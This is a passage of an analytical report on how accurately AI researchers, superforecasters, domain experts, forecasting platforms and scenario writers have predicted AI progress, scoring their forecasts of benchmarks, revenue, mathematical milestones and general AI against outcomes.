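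The HLMI date also moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The larger pool of respondents doesn't seem to be the cause, because Grace and colleagues found that adding venues had no notable effect on opinion. Even the 2023 answers to fixed-year questions, which gave later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the 2022 survey for both formats combined.

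Researchers had good reason to revise their forecasts after ChatGPT, but their forecasts for specific tasks moved surprisingly little. On the 32 repeated tasks, the average date came forward by one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. The date for HLMI, which covers "every task", came forward by 13 years. A group with a detailed picture of how AI would develop would have found it hard to make both changes. The HLMI date looks more like a measure of general mood, which had changed a great deal in 2023.

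Nobody will be able to score most of these forecasts for a long time. The earliest useful check will come in 2027, because the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by then. If it doesn't arrive, that will count only slightly in their favour, because they thought it unlikely.

### Famous problems in mathematics

In 2023 the survey added a question about long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The combined forecast was an even chance that AI would solve one within 27 years, by 2050. That was the longest forecast for any of the survey's 39 tasks, compared with 19 years for writing a high-quality machine-learning paper and 17 for wiring a new house.

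A further year of progress didn't bring the date closer. The median answer in the December 2024 survey was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The date moved slightly later, but that may only reflect a different way of combining the answers.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow (Kahn, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,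 2026).

The Riemann proof came just under two years after the survey, against a median forecast of more than 29 years. That is a delay ratio of about 0.07, which is further from 1 on the early side than any famous promise about self-driving cars is on the late side, except those with deadlines a few months away. Few people in any group expected the proof so soon, though Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, with forecasting it in July 2025.

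Alpöge guided the work, at least in its early stages, so his proof may not show that the researchers' forecast was wrong if the question meant an AI working alone. It would be strange, though, if the forecast meant that AI working with a mathematician would succeed in 2026 and AI by itself only in the 2050s.

The better defence is that an even chance by 2054 is compatible with some chance by 2026. Nobody can calculate the respondents' Brier score on the question without their probability for that year. But somebody who had put the chance at 5% would have a squared error of 0.90, so this defence doesn't help much.

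This miss is not a good reason to bring the survey's HLMI date forward by 28 years. The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2050, close to their date of 2047 for machines that could do everything. They seem to have thought that great mathematics would be one of the last things AI learned. But AI solved such problems while cars still couldn't drive themselves everywhere, so an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much weaker evidence that HLMI is near than the respondents' forecasts implied.

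## Did superforecasters or subject experts do better on AI?

Domain experts predicted the pace of AI progress after 2022 more accurately than superforecasters did, but both groups greatly underestimated it. Most of the evidence comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute. In a 2022 tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects combined. In a panel that began in 2025, they have mostly agreed about AI and have mostly underestimated what it could do.

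### How the 2022 tournament worked

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and the rest were domain experts, typically from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. Published accounts differ on which group had 80 members and which had 89.

Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and later merged the groups so that the two sides could debate and revise their forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share good arguments.

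Both groups answered the same questions over the same four months and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

### The AI results that surprised both groups

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred. Three of the four questions were about benchmarks, and the fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils.

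| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question about whether AI would do this well, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

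How far apart the groups look depends on the score. On the Olympiad question the arithmetic is:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gap | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 |
| Log score | ln 0.023 = −3.77 | ln 0.086 = −2.45 |

The squared gaps differ by only 0.12, because both groups were confident and wrong. The log scores differ by 1.32, the natural logarithm of 3.7, because the experts' probability was 3.7 times as high. On this result alone, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress should have moved to odds of 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts.

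The experts did better than the superforecasters, but the four questions provide little independent evidence of this because the same improvement in language models drove all four outcomes. The questions are closer to one test than to four, so multiplying their ratios, which gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, greatly overstates the evidence.

The Olympiad forecast also depended on which problems the organisers set. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this was partly luck, since the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve and the sixth was far beyond any system. If the organisers had set one more hard problem, both groups' low forecasts would have seemed right for another year. But if Epoch AI is right,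 AI had already reached the necessary level before the contest, so the forecasts underestimated AI as well as being unlucky in the choice of problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (2025) had a similar result. Biologists and superforecasters typically expected a language model to match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in 2030 or later. A model had already done so by the time the institute published the study on 1 July 2025. Like the AI researchers who gave future dates for poker programs that had already won, these forecasters seem not to have kept up with what existing systems could do, so any forecast they made of the next five years started from outdated information.

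### Why the groups were level overall

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

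Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields. This made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and carbon capture, but less accurate on AI. Forecasters can therefore have a good average record across many subjects and still be consistently wrong about the one that matters to the reader.

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily explain it. The institute also tested a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile, so superforecasters and subject experts both had knowledge or methods that the public lacked.

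Neither superforecasters nor subject experts beat the two simple baselines, no change and trend extrapolation. The baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. The no-change baseline would have done very poorly on the AI benchmarks, but it did well on average because the tournament covered many other topics.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels out errors in opposite directions, but most participants' forecasts on AI were too low, so less of the error cancelled out.

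### Accuracy and fears about the distant future

The organisers had hoped that results on near-term questions would show whose views on human extinction to trust. They divided participants into four bands by short-run accuracy and compared the bands' estimates of various risks by 2100. Accuracy had close to zero correlation with the size of the estimates for every risk. People with equally good records held very different views, so the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are not good evidence for their higher estimates of the danger from AI.

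*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought when there was little risk of an embarrassing result. Near-term forecasts carry that risk, which is a reason to take them more seriously.

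Some researchers need long-run numbers anyway. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, though it acknowledges that superforecasters and experts disagreed substantially. The accuracy results don't show which group's numbers to use. The way a question is asked can affect the estimate even more than the choice of group. In another of the institute's surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "one in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes.

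The next large batch of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would count heavily in the experts' favor, but a "no" would barely separate the groups, since the squared difference between forecast and outcome would be 0.0001 for superforecasters and 0.0081 for experts.

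### What the newer panel predicted

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, including leading computer scientists, economists and technical staff at AI companies. Not everyone answers every survey, and *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

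On most numerical questions, panellists give a lower figure, an upper figure and a median, which they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. For example, the median expert thought that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The experts also expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of the country's ride-hailing trips by then.

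Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Superforecasters mostly agreed with them but expected slightly less progress. Individual experts disagreed widely, however, and their disagreements accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The other half came from the uncertainty each expert expressed.

Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040, but reality has already overtaken several of the answers.

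| Measure | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, mathematics problems that could take a doctoral student days | Experts: 75% solved by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Experts: 60% chance by 2040 | Happened in 2026 |
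| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

A median forecast should be too low about half the time, so a single miss means little. Here nearly all the misses were underestimates, and some were very large. The expert forecast for FrontierMath has a delay ratio of about 0.2 at most. Todd, who sits on the panel and was more optimistic than most of its members, predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025.

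Experts' forecast of when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem was better than the AI researchers' survey answer of 2054. The experts put the chance at only 20% by 2030, according to Aigazine. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem settled the question in September 2026. The Riemann proof in November would have settled it too, even though a mathematician guided that work, because the question counts substantial assistance. The squared error is 0.64 for the 2030 forecast and 0.16 for the 2040 forecast, which was 60%. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them giving at least 81% and another quarter 30% or less.

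The programming miss is smaller than its percentages suggest. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. A reader's comment below the article points out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% would have meant solving about two. The other leading models had solved three between them, so counted together they were already ahead of the forecast. The site's problems change over time, which may be why Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

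The forecasts of task length use METR's measure, which rates the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Eighteen days later, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had doubled that record. The forecasts are for the end of the year, and in October Todd still thought his own forecast of six hours was on track. If he is right, both groups' median forecasts will prove much too low, even though they were made only eight months ahead.

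Panellists overestimated the growth of AI-assisted work, a measure of deployment, which is the opposite of the error on benchmarks. Murphy and colleagues note that panellists had seen a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. The later version implies about 4.1% for November 2024. Panellists who predicted 4% therefore expected the share to double in little more than a year, but it grew by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. Their forecast of the level was still too low because they started from the wrong number.

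Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Overall, he ranks superforecasters and the public among those who underestimated AI most over the period, with AI experts somewhat closer to what happened. Superforecasters had been cautious in 2022 and were still cautious in the new panel.

### The question about three futures

The institute misreported LEAP's most widely repeated number. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The institute wrongly reported the answers as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

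A predicted share of votes is not a probability. One panellist might be certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody would choose it, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both could answer 23%, but only the second thinks "rapid" could win the vote.

After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report in December 2025 to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to pick the rapid scenario. By then the original wording had spread. Aigazine, for instance, wrote that experts were "putting 23% odds on rapid AI progress".

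Critics also objected that the slow scenario was not very slow. In it, by 2030 AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall had no slower option to choose. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Both points are fair, but they mean that people who disagree completely about the future could all answer "slow". LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue don't have this problem, so they are a better basis for judging the panel.

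### How both groups changed their minds

In spring 2026, LEAP's eighth wave repeated a question from its first wave, nine months earlier. Panellists placed AI's likely effect by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological importance. Credit cards are at level 7 on the scale, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

| Group | First wave | Eighth wave |
|---|---|---|
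| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts and closed about half of the gap between them. In the first wave, the most common answer among superforecasters was that AI would most likely be a "technology of the decade" (level 7). By the eighth, it was "technology of the century" (level 8). Moving up was the right direction after so many low forecasts, but most individuals changed little. The institute found that, of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer and 11% moved down by more than a point.

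On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, and the experts' is 2030. The two groups also forecast when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at nearly all desk work for no more than five times the cost. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

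Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The experts gave a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065 if it arrives at all, so their overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, perhaps around 2057.

Superforecasters also sound more worried about AI's dangers than they did in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from the ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The median superforecaster saw a 70% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050, while the median expert put it at 62%. In the XPT, the two groups disagreed about far worse disasters and the experts were different people, so these results don't mean that the groups have swapped places. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly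 by 2030 and 2% if it advances slowly.

In that wave, both groups gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released them. The tenth wave, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered possible benefits such as longer lives, and nobody will be able to score those forecasts for years.

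AI's progress at forecasting has been easier to follow. In the fifth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, panellists forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary had made the superforecasters sound more "bullish" about this than they were. By July, several models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

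## How have open forecasting platforms and AI specialists done?

Open forecasting crowds have beaten chance on AI, but they have scored worse on it than on most other subjects. The closest forecasts of AI test scores came from a self-selected group of enthusiasts, many of them working in AI. At the start of 2025 they predicted that year's scores fairly well, but they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies later reported. Specialists who wrote detailed scenarios also forecast the technology better than they forecast politics or culture.

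### How Metaculus combines forecasts

For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus publishes the median of its users' probabilities, with more weight on recent ones. If three people answer on the same day with 80%, 60% and 20%, the crowd forecast is 60%. It stays at 60% if the most doubtful person drops to 1%, whereas a simple average would fall from 53% to 47%. For questions about a quantity or a date, each user gives a probability curve, and Metaculus averages the curves. The site hides the crowd forecast for a while after a question opens so that the first few answers don't sway the rest. It normally leaves bots' forecasts out of the crowd forecast.

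Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a second forecast, which gave more weight to users with good track records and pushed the result further from 50%.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2023, after a critic claimed that the site's AI forecasts were close to chance, Metaculus scored all 64 of its resolved yes-or-no questions on AI. The crowd's Brier score was 0.207 and the weighted forecast's was 0.182, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The crowd scored 0.108 on questions about all subjects that resolved in 2021.

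The AI questions may have been harder. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can't get a low Brier score if they often have to say 40% or 60%. When Metaculus simulated outcomes using the crowd's forecasts as the true probabilities, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

The crowd did better on 88 questions about quantities and dates. Metaculus scored these with a version of the Brier score that averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome over every possible cut-off. The crowd scored 0.096, while a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172.

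Open Philanthropy looked at a narrower set of questions, from a prize tournament it had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers. The analysis used a log score, on which higher is better and an even spread of probability earns zero. The crowd beat the even spread on about 70% of the questions and averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's questions about quantities and dates.

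The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but chance could explain that. The overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because some of the computing questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months depends partly on when conference deadlines fall.

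When the crowd's forecasts were too high, they were often far too high. The true value was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the crowd were well calibrated, the true value would fall between those two points four times as often as below the 10th percentile.

Most of these questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT came out, so the scores mainly measure how the crowd did before AI became a mass-market product.

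### The moving date for general AI

Metaculus's most quoted AI forecasts are its dates for two milestones. "Weakly general" AI must be a single system that passes a set of tests. "General" AI must also have robotic skills and pass a harder Turing test. The earlier dates below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in July 2023. The later ones come from Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, as it stood in February 2025.

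| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |

A year before the first of these forecasts, the crowd's date for general AI was mid-2057. The crowd moved it about 26 years earlier within a year, twice as far as the surveyed AI researchers moved their date for HLMI between 2022 and 2023. Either the crowd was badly wrong in 2022 or it overreacted.

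After that, the predicted wait for weakly general AI barely changed, from two and a half years in July 2023 to slightly longer in February 2025. Forecasters may have been naming the same interval out of habit, but any forecast with a long tail also moves later as time passes without the event. In February 2025 the crowd still saw a one-in-four chance that weakly general AI would come after March 2032. The predicted wait for general AI shortened from just over eight years to about seven and a half.

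### The Hypermind forecasts of 2021

One of the first clear signs that forecasters were underestimating AI came from another platform, Hypermind. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid its forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks over the next four years. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, two benchmarks that the XPT also used. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The MATH result was far outside the range they had considered likely.

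Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023 and compared them with other people's. The scores rose to 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He ranked the Metaculus crowd first, slightly ahead of himself, followed by the XPT's AI experts and then its superforecasters. He ranked Hypermind's forecasters last, and they had again underestimated the MMLU score. But they made their forecasts in 2021, before the surprising 2022 results that the others had seen.

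### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, began asking its readers and followers to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The participants followed the field closely, but they were not a representative sample of AI researchers or any other group.

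Survey respondents forecast the best score at the end of 2025 on each of five benchmarks. The starting scores below include those of o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
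| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change from the starting scores would have missed by 30. Most of that advantage came from Cybench and OSWorld, where respondents expected a large jump and scores rose even more. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was only slightly better than the no-change forecast.

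A third of the respondents on the final leaderboard answered before o3's results came out, when the best FrontierMath score was 2%. The near-perfect median on that benchmark therefore combines forecasts made with different information.

Respondents did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

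Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. The median respondent thought that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, giving a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Respondents doubted that a model could give real help to people without expert training, much as the biologists and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study had underestimated AI's laboratory skills.

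### Why the same people did worse outside the benchmarks

Epoch AI suggests that respondents had poorer data on AI's effects in the world than on benchmarks. Benchmarks have a published history of scores, and AI companies work to improve the ones that customers notice. Someone who keeps up with new models can extend the trend. OpenAI's risk ratings had changed too rarely to show a trend and depended on the company's own judgement. The revenue figures showed a trend, but it was short and the growth rate was about to rise.

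The forecasts were too high for public concern and too low for revenue, so enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the errors. People who exaggerated AI's importance should have overestimated both.

The result is also poor support for the respondents' views on HLMI, because those who expected HLMI after 2030, the median respondent's date, were just as accurate on the survey as those who expected it sooner. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still differ by decades on HLMI, because they disagree about how much those scores matter. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland remarks that a naive reader could take the accurate benchmark forecasts as a sign that HLMI is on track for 2030.

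Some well-known specialists beat most other entrants. Ajeya Cotra, who has long studied AI timelines, came third, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. The 2026 round covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. It closed to new entries on 25 January, and its questions run to the end of the year.

### What Kokotajlo expected of 2026

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Nardo (2026) concludes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the story's claims about technology hold up well, but most of its claims about politics and culture do not.

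In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to act as agents. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which Nardo counts as correct. He also described 2026 as the age of the AI assistant. Few people made such specific forecasts at the time.

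He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that would change people's political views, and an internet split into ideological zones, one of them perhaps run by a Christian coalition. The internet did not split, and Kokotajlo has said he was probably wrong about persuasion. He thinks propaganda increased, but less than he had feared.

A story like this is hard to score, because a reader can count one paragraph as one prediction or as six. Nardo also shares Kokotajlo's general outlook and writes of "our track record". Still, the misses are easy to see and are concentrated in the same subjects.

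### How the authors graded AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published a more elaborate scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI automates all coding and then becomes superintelligent, far beyond human ability, within 2027. They checked the scenario's numbers for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the speed they had described, a delay ratio of about 1.5. Unlike most forecasts of AI capability since 2022, their forecasts were too early.

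| Measure | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified started at 72% and rose only about a fifth as much as expected over the forecast period. It had still not reached 85% by December. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast revenue far more accurately than the AI Digest respondents did, but they published their forecast a few months later.

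The length of software tasks that AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace in the forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error. The graph therefore gave readers a forecast that was clearly too fast.

The authors had an obvious interest in a good grade, but they chose a less flattering calculation. Seven of their 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category, which gave the lower figure. Averaging the predictions one by one would have given 75%. They were more generous with the descriptive claims and called most of them on pace, but they admitted that one long passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it.

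The results of an outside count are similar. *AI 2027 Tracker* followed 53 predictions, and by April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 13 as ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as emerging or not yet testable. The 14 confirmed predictions are the safer number to quote, because "on track" is a judgement about an outcome still to come.

The scenario's clearest miss is again political. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI laboratories and computing power together by mid-2026, but Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

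*AI 2027* put the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion by July, so the larger had at least $50 billion. One of the graders wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since February.

The authors have moved their own dates back and forth. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff contributed to the scenario's timelines, had expected coding automation to take longer. During 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later, towards that view. In early 2026 they moved them earlier again, and Kokotajlo's median date for automating coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the rest of the scenario ran at 65% speed, its jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the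 authors put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The State of AI Report's yearly predictions

Nathan Benaich, whose firm Air Street Capital invests in AI companies, publishes an annual review of the field that ends with predictions for the next twelve months. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of these predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% fully correct, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The latest batch was the weakest on full hits, with two out of ten.

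Benaich and his co-authors grade their own predictions, and an investor's firm can gain if readers expect certain companies or technologies to succeed. They publish a reason for each verdict, so readers can disagree. For example, the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the leading, mostly American labs on a major leaderboard. It counted this as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a ranking for web development. The prediction's wording allows that, but a reader who expected China to take the overall lead would have been misled.

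The predictions have no probabilities, so a hit rate near one-half could be excellent or poor, depending on how likely the events were. The authors say they choose mostly unlikely events, but they don't say how unlikely.

Comparing the topics avoids some of that problem. Up to the 2024 report, predictions about companies' products and behaviour scored 75% with half credit, and those about research scored 63%. Geopolitics and investment both scored 38%, but each had only four predictions. Many misses were right about the direction but too early. In 2023, for instance, the report predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, but it took longer.

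### Have AI systems caught up with human forecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute started ForecastBench in 2024 to compare language models with people. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that the best models of the time were only about as accurate as the median of a group from the general public.

The Forecasting Research Institute based its July 2026 claim of parity with superforecasters on several AI systems. The top-ranked system came from Cassi AI, whose software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the answers of several models. Others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data couldn't rule out that these systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate, but that doesn't show that they were.

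Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, with long histories that a program can look up. The others come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Cassi's system was the first named AI to rank above the superforecasters on the platform and market questions.

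Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise them, although they normally rely heavily on discussion and updating. The AI systems have kept improving since. Good Judgment also complained that many of the questions were unlike those governments and companies ask. A model may also just repeat the market price it is given, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

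Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested the last objection. Human and AI participants saw a market or crowd forecast about ten days old. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that forecast, and none was demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. Copying the forecast can therefore explain how a weak model gets a respectable score, but it can't explain any difference between Cassi and the superforecasters, who also saw the forecast.

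Dominus also reports a Brier score of 0.077 for the markets and crowds themselves, on 3,175 resolved questions. This score doesn't show how well prediction markets forecast AI, because the questions cover every subject and about half were nearly settled, with forecasts within five points of 0% or 100%.

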